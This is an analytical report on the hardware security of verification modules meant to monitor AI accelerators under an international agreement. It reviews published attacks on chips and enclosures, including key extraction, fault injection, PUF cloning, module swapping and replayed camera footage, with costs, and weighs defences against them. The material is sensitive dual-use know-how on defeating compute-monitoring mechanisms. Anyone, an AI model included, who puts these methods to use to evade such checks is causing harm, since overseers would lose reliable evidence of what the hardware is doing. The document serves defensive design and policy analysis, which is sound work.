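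After that, the paper on the attack gives one day of sample preparation and a few hours of beam time for each target. The estimate in the technical report is more cautious, at one to two days. A university laboratory rents out a suitable machine for about $200 per hour, or two to three times as much with an operator. Five hours with an operator would cost $2,000 to $3,000, which agrees with the "few k$" of beam time mentioned in the talk. A machine costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run.

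IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) concludes that the attack adds little risk for products in which every device has its own key. That is reasonable for consumer electronics, where a single device is rarely worth several thousand dollars to a thief. It is less reassuring for a verification module, because a state could use one stolen key to hide the work of an accelerator that costs far more than the theft.

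### Does the chip survive?

The ion-beam attack destroys the chip. Grinding removes the wires that connect its transistors, and the attackers didn't need to protect anything outside the memory. The host would have the key but no working module, so it would need another device to use the key in and would have to hide or explain the loss of the original.

The host state would also have only one chance at each key. Zonenberg and colleagues expect a real attacker to obtain several samples in case one breaks during preparation, but extra samples help only if they all contain the same secret. In one of their tests, a different method of removing layers left an excellent surface but turned every bit in the memory into a 1.

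The fault attacks are more useful to the host because the chip still works afterwards. In an appendix to their paper, Muench and colleagues list irreversible changes to the chip for Cullen's attack and the laser attack, but not for Muench's voltage glitch or Hextree's electromagnetic pulses. If the verification chip had a flaw like those the last two attacks exploit, the host could copy the key and put the genuine module back in its server, and an inspector might find nothing wrong with the chip. The parties should therefore worry more about a cheap glitch that leaves no marks than about an ion beam that reads every bit.

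### The revised chip

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a corrected version, A4, in July 2025. The company fixed the weaknesses behind all four fault attacks by changing the chip's wiring, including the wiring that stores its start-up program. It did not fix the antifuse memory, but promised advice on storing secrets more safely.

In September 2026, a laser attack recovered the secret from a revised chip. Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, describes the attack in *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026). The team set up the chip as in the original challenge, with debugging permanently off and the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. They used the faint infrared light from switching transistors to find the register that could turn debugging back on. They then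 changed the two necessary bits with laser pulses at two nearby positions and read the secret through the debugging port.

The attack required about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. The team also had to open the back of the chip and replace a lost electrical connection with a copper wire, but the chip kept working. The revision had therefore blocked the cheap attacks but had not made the secret safe from a well-equipped laboratory.

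This attack also exploited a design choice. The chip stores its "debugging off" setting in eight places and takes a vote among them, so changing one copy has no effect. But the designers also included a register that overrides the setting, and two of its bits were enough to restore access. A verification chip could leave out the override or the whole debugging port.

One of the chip's defences has fared better. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 to anyone who could recover a key by measuring the chip's power use during AES encryption. The encryption software splits sensitive values into random parts and shuffles the order of its operations. After almost six months, nobody had won. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, the company then switched off the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of an early winner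 is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the defence would stop a state, which could spend thousands of times the prize and would have no reason to announce its success.

### What carries over to a verification chip

The antifuse attack is the part most likely to work on a verification chip, because it relies on how the memory stores a bit. IOActive thinks it highly likely that every product using the same family of Synopsys memory on TSMC's 40 nm process is vulnerable. It expects the method to work on other antifuse memories, but had not tested any when it published the attack.

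A 28 nm process would probably not stop this attack. If the cells shrank in proportion to the node's name, they would measure about 0.40 by 0.31 micrometres, still far larger than the details a good ion-beam machine can resolve. At 90 nm they would be more than twice as wide as at 40 nm, which would make the image easier to capture but remove no major obstacle. The choice among mature nodes therefore matters less for stealing the key than for circuit edit.

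One of the main recommended defences would work poorly on a treaty chip. Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to encrypt the memory's contents with a circuit elsewhere on the chip. A thief would have to find that circuit among millions of logic gates and work out the encryption key built into it. But if the parties publish the design so that everyone can inspect it, they also publish that key. The encryption would have to use something unique to each chip and absent from the design file.

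A physically unclonable function (PUF) could supply it. This is a circuit whose random manufacturing variations yield a number that differs from chip to chip. TROPIC01, a security chip with a largely public design, combines bits from a PUF with bits from permanent memory to form some of its internal keys. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how well this worked against a laboratory with access to the design.

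The public code helped the attackers choose their target, a few instructions near the end of the signature check. They began in late December 2025 and first succeeded about five weeks later. The attack used one fault to install a false program and another to start it, and took about an hour on average. Some of the faults did not set off the chip's laser detectors. The chip's extra layer of protection still kept the program from reading the secrets, and another month of work did not change that. The manufacturer, Tropic Square, then found a way to reach the secrets from a false program, and Ledger's team looked again and found one too.

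A verification chip could avoid many of the RP2350's weaknesses by having fewer features. The RP2350 has four processor cores, a way to load programs over USB, several ways to restart and a debugging port, and the attackers used most of these. Muench and colleagues include complicated start-up procedures among the dangers the contest exposed. The simplest kind of verification chip needs few such features, and its designers could spend far more than a dollar on each chip.

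Replacing a flawed verification chip would be harder to organise than it was for Raspberry Pi, which replaced its flawed chip in less than a year. Raspberry Pi needed nobody else's permission, and its customers could buy the new version. The treaty parties would have to agree on a new design, manufacture it under observation, inspect samples and replace every module in service. The host could keep exploiting the flaw until its own modules were replaced. The parties would therefore benefit from their own public contest before installing the first module, with prizes large enough to attract laboratories that own the expensive equipment.

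## Could the host make its own copy and swap it in?

A host with the design file and a 28 nm plant can make its own copies of the verification chip. The parties can hardly prevent this, because they would choose an old process partly so that each of them can manufacture on it. The copies would do the same calculations as the genuine chips and could look the same under a microscope. They would lack only the attestation keys and the tiny physical variations that distinguish each genuine chip.

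### Copying an open design

An open design may include only the logic, which describes what the circuit does, or also the layout, which inspectors compare with their images. But a layout contains the plant's standard cells, which plants usually keep confidential. Flashbots found that the most advanced process with openly published manufacturing files was 130 nm, though they thought some plants might publish their 28 nm files because these have lost much of their commercial value. Rival states could also share the files privately.

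If the host's plant runs the same process as the plant that made the originals, the host can copy them exactly. If it runs a different 28 nm process, its engineers have to lay out the logic again with their own cells. A chip industry does this routinely, and the copy would behave like the original. But its cells would look different under an electron microscope, and a cut through the chip could show different materials and layer thicknesses. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) note in *CRESS* that a laboratory with a database of manufacturing processes can use such measurements to identify which process made a chip.

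### Copying a closed design

A secret design would slow the host down, but the host could reasonably refuse a chip it could not examine. To recover the layout, a laboratory dissolves the package in acid and usually cuts through one sample to measure its layers. It then strips another sample layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope, taking up to 1,000 images. Software joins the images, lines up the layers and marks the wires, vias and transistors. It identifies the standard cells and traces the wires between them to produce a netlist, a list of every cell and its connections.

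The host needs only the polygons to print an exact copy, but to alter the chip usefully it also has to find out what parts of the netlist do, such as which part compares a measurement with its limit.

The amount of imaging depends less on the node than one might expect:

pixels per layer = area of the circuit ÷ area of one pixel

If every feature becomes 0.7 times as wide, the circuit takes up half the area, but each pixel must also cover half the area, so the number of pixels stays about the same. The work therefore grows mainly with the number of cells and layers. Smaller nodes also have thinner layers, which are harder to remove evenly, and finer, more closely spaced wires, which software more easily confuses.

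*SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuits. The work on manufactured chips mostly covers nodes from 180 to 28 nm. Only four papers deal with nodes of 22 nm or below, and none with gate-all-around transistors. University budgets probably explain part of this gap, since the equipment costs millions of dollars. A state could go further, but it would still need several samples and people to correct the software's mistakes. Software that correctly identified 99.9% of the cells in a million-cell chip would still get 1,000 wrong.

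Keeping the design secret may also matter less than it seems. Hepp and colleagues asked specialists to rate what makes a hardware attack serious, on a scale from 0 to 1. The specialists gave open designs an average of 0.87 and closed designs 0.41, but they gave this factor a weight of only 0.35, about half the weight they gave to the attack's difficulty. These numbers are rough, because the 21 interviews included the five authors and the team had to discard two interviews completely. Still, they suggest that a closed design would delay a capable host without stopping it.

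### What the host could do with a copy

If the host could copy the module, it could swap in an altered version that reports whatever the host wants. Without a copy, the host could still edit the original with an ion beam, but each edit might destroy a module it cannot replace. Cloning would let the host change the design file before printing and then make thousands of identical altered chips.

Swapping in its own copy would give the host a power that normally belongs only to the maker. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) leaves the deployment stage out of its analysis of hardware Trojans because nobody can insert one into a packaged chip, but a host that replaces the whole chip could build one into the substitute before packaging it. It could even use the look-alike cells that defeat an electron microscope, unless the parties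 had banned them from the design. But the substitute must sign with the original chip's key, so the host would have to steal that key first.

A faithful copy could also help the host hide the theft of a key. Reading the key from permanent memory may destroy the original module, and the host can then put the copy in its place in the server. If inspectors only look at the outside, the replacement could be a different chip in a matching package, provided it answers the verifier's challenges.

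The host might also keep its copies in a laboratory and practise on them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI data centres, warns that a state could test attacks on replicas in secret and use only those that proved reliable. Hepp and colleagues describe how researchers took one chip apart to find its flip-flops, then aimed a laser at the same places on a second chip. Knowing these locations and the circuit's timing made the attack several hundred times faster.

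Practice copies need no key, so proving the identity of the installed chips does not stop the host from making them. Limiting the number of genuine samples would not help much either, because the host can make its own copies. Copies made with a different process would be less useful for tuning a laser or a voltage glitch, since their transistors would respond differently. A host whose own plant made some of the treaty chips would not have this problem, because it could use the same process.

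### A fingerprint in the silicon

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is meant to give each chip an identity that isn't in the design file. Chipmakers most often build PUFs from SRAM, the ordinary memory in most digital chips. When the power comes on, accidental differences between the transistors in each memory cell determine whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1, and most cells start with the same value every time.

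Adi and Mars (2018), in *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment*, give an error rate of about 6% at room temperature and 8% in extreme heat or cold. If a chip's identity depends on 256 cells, each repeat reading would contain about 15 errors at room temperature. Two different chips would disagree on about 128 cells, if every cell is independent and equally likely to start as 0 or 1. A verifier who allowed up to 64 differences would hardly ever mistake one for the other.

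The chip can turn this pattern into a key each time it starts, using stored correction data to remove the errors, so the key doesn't have to be kept in permanent memory. A clone made from the same layout would have a different pattern, compute a different key and fail the verifier's first challenge.

This protection works only if the host cannot learn the pattern. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), a review of these methods, points out that an attacker may be able to predict a chip's responses even if every chip is unique. The attacker can also try to read or change the correction data.

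### Copying the fingerprint

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, made one chip reproduce another's response. They first recorded the values in the target's memory cells at startup, according to Adi and Mars by detecting the faint light from its transistors. They then used an ion beam to trim transistors in a second chip from the back, so that its cells would start with the same values. The second chip gave an identical response, and its memory still worked. The first clone took about twenty hours of laboratory time, and later ones took less than three.

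The chip was an ATmega328P, a cheap microcontroller. *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013) puts its feature size at about 600 nm, so the experiment was far easier than it would be on a 28 nm chip. Trimming hundreds of cells would also give the host hundreds of chances to damage the clone. If the PUF used 1,000 cells, about 500 of the clone's cells would start with the wrong value. But Adi and Mars report that designers make error correction tolerate at least 25% wrong bits, so the host would need to fix only somewhat more than half of the 500, leaving some room for ordinary errors.

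But a host with its own plant could more easily clone the module once it knows the target's pattern, by storing that pattern in ordinary memory and designing the clone to use it instead of the PUF. The same altered layout would work for every module, and nobody would have to trim a transistor. The verifier receives only signed messages, so it could not tell the difference. Security therefore depends mostly on keeping the host from reading the pattern, and the node gives some protection against that.

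Nedospasov and colleagues read memory by scanning a laser across the back of a chip and measuring how local heating changed its electric current. A single scan revealed about 500 bytes on the 600 nm chip and 900 bytes on a 300 nm one. In a later paper, *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, the same group used the method on a 180 nm chip. They could no longer see individual cells in the image but could still recover the whole response. Dense memory on a 28 nm chip is much finer, so the host would probably need a special lens to read it. The host could instead attack the registers that receive the response, which are larger than the memory cells.

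Reading an SRAM PUF's pattern does not destroy it, contrary to the usual argument for PUFs. Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing the response. They attribute this to a conflict between reliability and tamper detection. Manufacturers want a PUF to give the same response despite heat, age and changes in voltage, but a circuit unaffected by all of these is also likely to be unaffected by tampering.

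*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) still calls exact physical cloning infeasible with current technology. That may be true if "exact" means copying every electrical property of every transistor, but the 2013 clone only had to produce the right bits. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure chips that outsiders could check, attributes the security of PUFs to the limits of today's measuring techniques and says these may improve.

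As a defense, Helfmeier and colleagues recommended making the PUF's response depend on the chip's physical condition, so that opening the chip changes the key. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes how some designers now extend this to protective foil around a whole device. Flashbots prefers PUFs based on signal speed, which it considers harder to attack invasively than SRAM PUFs. But an attacker who can collect enough responses from such a circuit may be able to predict the rest with a mathematical model. A chip largely avoids that risk if it uses its PUF only to make an internal key and never reveals the responses.

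Another proposal is to test whether the fingerprint varies naturally. *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), the industry association SEMI's account of a conference talk, reports the view of Bertrand Cambou, of the company High Entropy Security, that SRAM PUFs can sometimes be replicated. He suggests measuring a chip repeatedly and using AI to recognise the noise and drift of a real device. This might expose a clone that always returns the same recorded fingerprint. But a state could also record the noise and design its clone to imitate it.

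### Keeping track of the genuine chips

Many manufacturers generate a key elsewhere and load it into the finished chip, so anyone involved in that step could keep a copy. Flashbots recommend generating the key inside the chip from electrical noise, with storage that only the noise generator can write to, and adding a PUF so that an attacker has to defeat both. The parties could have each module create its key in front of inspectors from both sides and record the matching public number immediately. This keeps insiders from copying the key, but it doesn't stop the host from extracting it later. The write restriction doesn't protect against a clone either, because the host can design the clone's storage to accept a stolen key.

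A verifier can use a register of physical fingerprints to expose a clone that has the right key. Arms-control researchers proposed a version of this for strategic weapons, using tags full of reflective particles whose random arrangement would be hard to reproduce. *Glitter PUF* (Moeskops, 2024) develops a similar idea for detecting tampering from photographs of glitter. If the verifier has photographed such a tag on each module, a clone will need a matching tag as well as the key. The tag must be firmly attached to the part it is meant to identify, or the host can move it to the clone. An inspector must also examine the tag with trusted equipment, since the host could show a remote camera an old picture.

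The register would be most useful if each entry linked a module's tag, public key and assigned server. An inspector could then have the module in a particular server sign a fresh number while checking its tag. The inspector would have to make sure the module itself produced the signature, because a dummy could pass the number to another computer that held the key.

Exchanging chips at random would make a swap harder to plan. Flashbots propose assigning chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer cannot send a doctored one to a chosen target. Treaty parties could mix chips from both sides' plants and distribute them at random among data centres in both countries. Later, inspectors could choose installed modules without warning, replace them and take the removed ones to a laboratory, which could detect a clone if its layout differed from the genuine chip's.

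The inspectors would have to take each module immediately, because a host that stole the key without damaging the original could keep the genuine module and put it back before a planned visit. Destructive examination could also lead the host to accuse the inspectors of planting evidence, since Flashbots point out that images of a dismantled chip do not prove which chip it was. Representatives of both sides would therefore need to stay with the module from its removal from the server until its examination under the microscope.

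Liveness pings help protect modules between visits, because extracting a key may keep a chip offline for a day or more. The verifier could refuse to trust any module that had been silent for longer than an agreed period until inspectors had examined it. This rule would work better against slow, destructive attacks than against fault injection or power measurements that leave the chip running, and the verifier would also have to investigate ordinary breakdowns.

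All these checks depend on starting with a genuine module. If the host substituted its own chip before registration, the verifier would record the clone's key and treat it as genuine from then on. Flashbots estimates that up to ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and delivery. The treaty parties would need to count the chips leaving the plant, including rejects, and escort them through packaging, key generation and installation. Otherwise the plant could make an extra wafer of genuine chips, and the host would not need to clone one.

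The working draft on AI data centres goes further and requires physical security throughout the system's life. It calls for continuous monitoring of who enters and what equipment they touch, and would never rely on PUFs, seals or signing keys as the only defence. That is a sensible standard for a chip the host can manufacture. It also means the chip's low price is a poor guide to the cost of the whole arrangement.

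### Would a leading-edge chip stop the host?

Plants in China, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe can make 28 nm chips in large numbers. Far fewer manufacturers can make chips at around 7 nm, but China's SMIC is one of them. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make 2 nm-class chips in volume, at plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Using a 7 nm chip would therefore stop many smaller states from making faithful copies, but not the United States or China, the two countries most likely to dominate an AI agreement. Using a 2 nm chip could stop China but not the United States, and China would have little reason to trust it.

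A host that could not print a faithful copy might still make a convincing substitute. A verification chip that reads a sensor and signs a few numbers does so little work that a 28 nm chip could imitate a 2 nm one. A difficult calculation with a short deadline might not expose the substitute, because the host could pass the problem to a faster processor nearby. Inspectors would have to look inside the chip to detect the swap, but they would not have to read every transistor. A cut through the chip would show that it came from a much older process.

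A leading-edge chip would also leave the host with few copies to practise on, although it could still experiment on any samples it received for inspection. The verifier can get some of these advantages from a 28 nm chip made on a process that the host's plants do not run, because a laboratory could then recognise the host's copies from their cells and layers. The host would have to accept a foreign-made chip, and would probably ask in return to choose the plant that makes the modules for its rival's data centres.

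## Can enclosures, shields and sensors protect a chip that is easy to edit?

Large transistors help the host only if it can reach them. The parties could choose whichever process is easiest to inspect and rely on a barrier around the chip to stop the host from reaching it unnoticed. Makers of security hardware have used such barriers for decades. Cryptographic coprocessors, the small computers that guard encryption keys for banks, often sit inside an enclosure that reacts when someone tries to open it.

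A tamper-evident barrier only has to leave traces that an inspector can find, while a tamper-responsive one has to detect the intrusion as it happens and then erase its secrets or disable itself. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify an agreement, because the parties only need to know that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. They argue that hardware that enforces the agreement, for example by refusing to run without a licence, needs a tamper response, because a state that has decided to break the agreement openly will not mind leaving traces. Confidential data also needs a tamper response, since discovering a theft later does not undo it.

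A verification module mostly needs tamper evidence, but it also has to keep its attestation key secret. If the host extracts the key in January and an inspector finds the damage in July, the host has had six months to sign false reports. The module should therefore erase its key when someone opens it, as well as show the damage, but it doesn't have to destroy the accelerator.

### Seals and cameras

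A seal is a loop of wire or fibre, or a patterned label, fixed across a lid so that lifting the lid breaks the seal. The inspector records the seal's unique pattern and checks it on the next visit. Cameras keep watch between visits. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing both from nuclear monitoring, and point out that data centres typically have cameras already. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, recommends research on using seals and cameras to make accelerators already in service tamper-evident.

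An intruder can try to open a seal and close it again without visible damage, replace it with a forgery, or enter through another panel. Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators undetected. Their doubt is reasonable if the verifier controls the cameras. But the host controls the building, the guards and the electricity, so it could replay old footage unless the cameras sign their images and the verifier investigates every interruption.

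Cameras help most against attacks that require a laboratory. An ion-beam machine works on a sample in a vacuum chamber, so the host has to remove the module from the server, and the cameras only have to show that nobody has removed it. They help much less against a voltage glitch, which the host might deliver through the server's power supply with nobody in the room.

Repairs give the host an excuse to open a server. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend rules for access during maintenance, and tests in which people try to defeat the whole arrangement. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years. None of this depends on the chip's process node.

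### Enclosures that detect a hole

The next layer is a box or wrapping whose walls contain a mesh, a thin conducting track that zigzags across the whole surface. A circuit inside measures the track's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to store electric charge). If a drill cuts the track, the measurement changes and the circuit erases the key.

The host might get past the mesh by drilling a hole narrower than the gap between tracks, or by attaching a wire that carries the current around a section before cutting that section. It might also chill the memory so that its contents last longer after the power goes off. Designers respond with finer tracks and with sensors for light, radiation, low temperature and sudden changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that the host cannot defeat the protection by disabling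 one.

The sensors also have to work while the module is unplugged, so they need a battery. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that set out an early version of the proposal, suggests supplying power during shipping and designing the device so that losing power triggers the response. The host then could not defeat the module by waiting for the battery to run down, but an ordinary battery failure would ruin a genuine module.

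A cover based on a physically unclonable function (PUF) reduces the dependence on a battery. The mesh's electrical properties vary randomly from one cover to the next, and the module computes its key by measuring them at startup, so it stores no finished key for the host to steal while it is off. If the host has drilled through the cover, the measurements change and the module cannot compute the right key.

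A PUF cover works less well once the module is running. Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks, while active sensors can respond in roughly milliseconds. The key also passes through wires and registers, where the host could read it with a needle or a laser. Petrie and Aarne propose arranging the parts so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the cover. PUF covers probably also face the conflict between reliability and tamper detection that Helfmeier and colleagues found in chips. A cover has to give the same key despite heat and age, so it must tolerate some change in its measurements, and a small enough hole might go undetected.

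A designer could use radio waves to protect a larger box instead of lining it with mesh. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system in which a transmitter and a receiver measure how radio waves travel through the space around the protected hardware. The measurements depend on the position of everything nearby, so a monitor compares them with a stored reference and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Petrie and Aarne caution that the detection tests on this prototype used only metal probes. A thin glass or plastic tool would probably disturb the waves less.

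Every sensor of this kind needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches smaller tools but causes more false alarms. Suppose each module raises one false alarm per century. Across 10,000 modules, that is 100 a year, or about two a week. If every alarm erases a key, inspectors have to replace about two modules a week, and the host could try to pass off a failed attack as another false alarm.

### How much to put inside

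The flexHEG proposal leaves the size of the enclosure open. It could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack, and Petrie and Aarne mention an entire data centre as the extreme case. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But they have more surface to attack, and something inside them breaks more often:

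chance that something fails = 1 − (1 − chance that one accelerator fails)^number of accelerators

If each accelerator had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 52% chance of at least one failure that month. Without spares, someone would have to open the rack every couple of months. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares, which is easier when the accelerators connect through central switches than when they form a grid in which each one passes on its neighbours' data.

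Heat is the other obstacle. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through without letting tools in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the box, and radio sensing to check that nobody has altered it. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

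A small verification module avoids most of these difficulties. It does so little work that designers could seal it in solid resin, even if it were made on an older process that uses more energy per operation. But sealing only the module leaves its connection to the accelerator exposed, and the host could move an intact module to an idle accelerator. The parties would need at least a seal and a camera on that connection, or a larger enclosure around both the module and the accelerator.

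### The record of certified enclosures

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, with four levels of security. The highest, level 4, requires a complete enclosure that detects and responds to attempts to get in. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly known breaks, but found it unclear how well the devices would withstand attacks by a state.

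They add that an attacker did break an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758. The attacker extracted a key by misusing commands that the device's software accepted, so the attack provides little evidence about the enclosure's strength. It still matters for a treaty, because someone can extract a key through a module's ordinary connections even if the enclosure is perfect.

The lack of publicly known breaks is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. Petrie and Aarne report that makers disclose little about how these devices resist tampering, because hardware security relies heavily on secrecy. *Anti-Tamper Radio* quotes the documentation of one security product, which describes a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers the erasure of secrets. Outsiders cannot judge a design from such a brief description. A state that had defeated one of these enclosures would also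 have good reason to keep that secret.

### Shields inside the chip

If the host gets through the enclosure, it must then get past any protection in the chip itself. Many security chips have a shield of monitored wires in the top metal layer, but an attacker with an ion beam can cut a hole between widely spaced wires or reroute a shield signal around the hole.

In *A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding*, Wang, Shi and colleagues moved the shield deeper into the chip. They routed signal wires that the circuit already needed through the sixth of nine metal layers, directly above the wires that carried the key. A second copy of each signal ran lower down. If someone cut an upper wire, the two copies would disagree and the chip could erase its key. This design needs no separate circuit to generate shield signals, and its shield wires are harder to reach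 and reroute than wires in the top layer.

They tested the idea on computer layouts of two encryption circuits, AES and the older DES, using design rules for a 32 nm process. They measured the exposed area, which is where an attacker could drill to a sensitive wire without completely cutting a wire above it.

| | AES circuit | DES circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in exposed area from a top-layer shield | Under 18% | Under 18% |
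| Reduction from the internal shield, against the best ion beam considered | 78% | 55% |
| Sensitive wires with no exposed spot, internal shield and best beam | 80% | 70% |
| Extra chip area | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| Extra power | 5.9% | 15.2% |
| Extra wiring | 17% | 40% |

Against a crude beam, which can only cut holes as wide as they are deep, the internal shield removed 90% of the exposed area. The deeper shield is clearly better, but it still leaves 20% to 30% of the sensitive wires within reach of the best beam. Access to those wires might not be enough to read a whole key, but a host that wants to edit the circuit may need only one wire, so the designers would have to put the most important control signals in the best-protected positions.

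A node much older than 28 nm would weaken this defence. Its wires are usually farther apart, and it often has fewer metal layers, which leaves less room for a shield between the sensitive wires and the surface. A 28 nm chip can have about ten layers, enough for the arrangement Wang and colleagues tested. But they considered only attacks from the front, and the host would probably attack from the back, where there are no metal layers to hold a shield.

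### Sensors and duplicate circuits

Sensors on the chip can respond to an attack from either side. A light sensor trips when light frees charge in the silicon, so it can react to a laser pulse or to daylight entering an opened package. A voltage sensor compares the supply voltage with a stable reference. Other circuits detect clock ticks that arrive too early or logic that finishes too late.

Attackers got past sensors like these on the RP2350 and TROPIC01. Each sensor protects only the area around it, so a designer has to spread many across the chip.

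Sensors have to cover a larger area on a chip made at an older node. Judging by the chips that Puschner and colleagues inspected, a circuit takes up more than six times as much area at 90 nm as at 28 nm. The spacing of sensors may also depend on the type of transistor. Dutertre, De Castro and colleagues found that a laser affects an ordinary transistor from much farther away than a silicon-on-insulator one, so a light sensor on an ordinary chip might also detect a laser from farther away. If so, a silicon-on-insulator chip would be harder to disturb but would need more closely spaced sensors, and designers would have to test this trade-off.

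The chip can also detect errors in its own computation. In lockstep, two processors run the same instructions, and a comparator stops the chip if their results differ. The host then has to cause the same error in both. Petrie and Aarne suggest having three processors from different manufacturers vote on each action, which could also defeat a hardware Trojan in one of them. But they warn that a single corrupted processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator. Voting can also fail if the host can override the result, as Ledger Donjon did on the revised RP2350.

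Masking splits each secret into random parts. It works best with sensors that detect a stopped clock or an altered supply voltage, because Krachenfels and colleagues had to stop the clock and alter the voltage to read a masked key with a laser.

A verification chip has plenty of room for these defences because its main task needs so little logic. At the density of the 28 nm test chip, a million logic cells fit into about 0.7 square millimetres, and three copies into about 2. At 90 nm, three copies would need at least 12 square millimetres, which is still feasible. Inspection is the bigger problem. Duplicate logic gives inspectors more cells to check, but they can use the same methods. Sensors are harder to inspect because their sensitivity can depend on doping and on small differences in size. A maker could weaken one without changing anything that an ordinary electron image would show.

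### What exists for AI hardware

The 2024 memo required that nobody have a technically viable way past the checks, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It forecast a demonstration of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given enough investment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne's report, mentions a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the full design or tested it against physical attack.

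Work on individual parts has gone further. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a conference talk (Mehmet, 2025), described experiments in which small explosive charges destroyed an Nvidia P100, an older accelerator. The argument for explosives is that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing data. Four of the eight tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it off its board, and the other three left it intact or had an unclear result. Mehmet considers the method reliable when the charge is in the right place, but eight tests of several different arrangements are too few to establish that. Later work would still have to connect the charge to a tamper sensor and make the device safe to ship and handle.

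A treaty that only verifies past behaviour has little need for accelerators that destroy themselves when tampered with. Erasing one key is quicker and safer than blowing up an accelerator, and a false alarm does far less damage.

At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says that the company's product prevents modifications at the nanometre scale. This is a company's description of its own product, so the parties to a treaty would want to see results from hostile testing before relying on the enclosures.

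### Who checks the enclosure?

The enclosure is another device that either side might have sabotaged. It could have a hidden weakness that lets the host in, or a hidden microphone or transmitter that spies on the host's data centre. The radio method requires a transmitter anyway. Petrie and Aarne keep the enclosure separate from the processor partly so that different parties can make them. The parties could then cut open and inspect random samples of both.

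A mesh should be much easier to inspect than a chip, because its tracks are far larger than transistors. But if the enclosure resembles today's certified devices, its maker will want to keep how it works secret, and a rival state has no reason to accept that. If the parties publish the design, the host can build copies and practise on them until it finds a way in.

An enclosure also keeps inspectors away from the chip, and a mesh or resin would block infrared inspection. With a PUF cover, opening the module destroys its key, so inspectors can't examine the chip inside without making the module unusable. The parties would have to give up routine checks of installed chips and instead remove a sample for destructive examination.

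### Evidence instead of invulnerability

Few people who have studied these protections expect them to keep a state out any time soon. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more hopeful about verification as a whole, but mainly because physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready.

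Ansari argues that it is a mistake to demand a tamper-proof chip, and sets a different standard for each kind of adversary. For companies and well-funded non-state groups, breaking the protection should cost more than obeying the rules. A state can afford laboratories that edit and probe chips, so the aim should be to make its attacks leave evidence. Inspectors might find this evidence on the device, in a cross-section of the chip, or in a mismatch with the register of genuine modules. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors rely on accounting, visits and surveillance, and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

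The argument is persuasive for verification, because a host that expects to be caught loses most of what it hoped to gain by cheating. Ansari supports it partly with a weaker claim, that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. An RP2350 key costs $2,000 to $3,000 in beam time, so 10,000 keys would cost $20 million to $30 million, which a state with a large AI programme could easily pay. The host is more likely to be deterred by the number of modules it would have to remove, damage and explain.

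Petrie and Aarne likewise want to ensure that cheating isn't worthwhile. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, claiming that surprise inspections made violations less attractive. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The IAEA is a better model because its inspectors regularly visit declared sites and check what they find against records.

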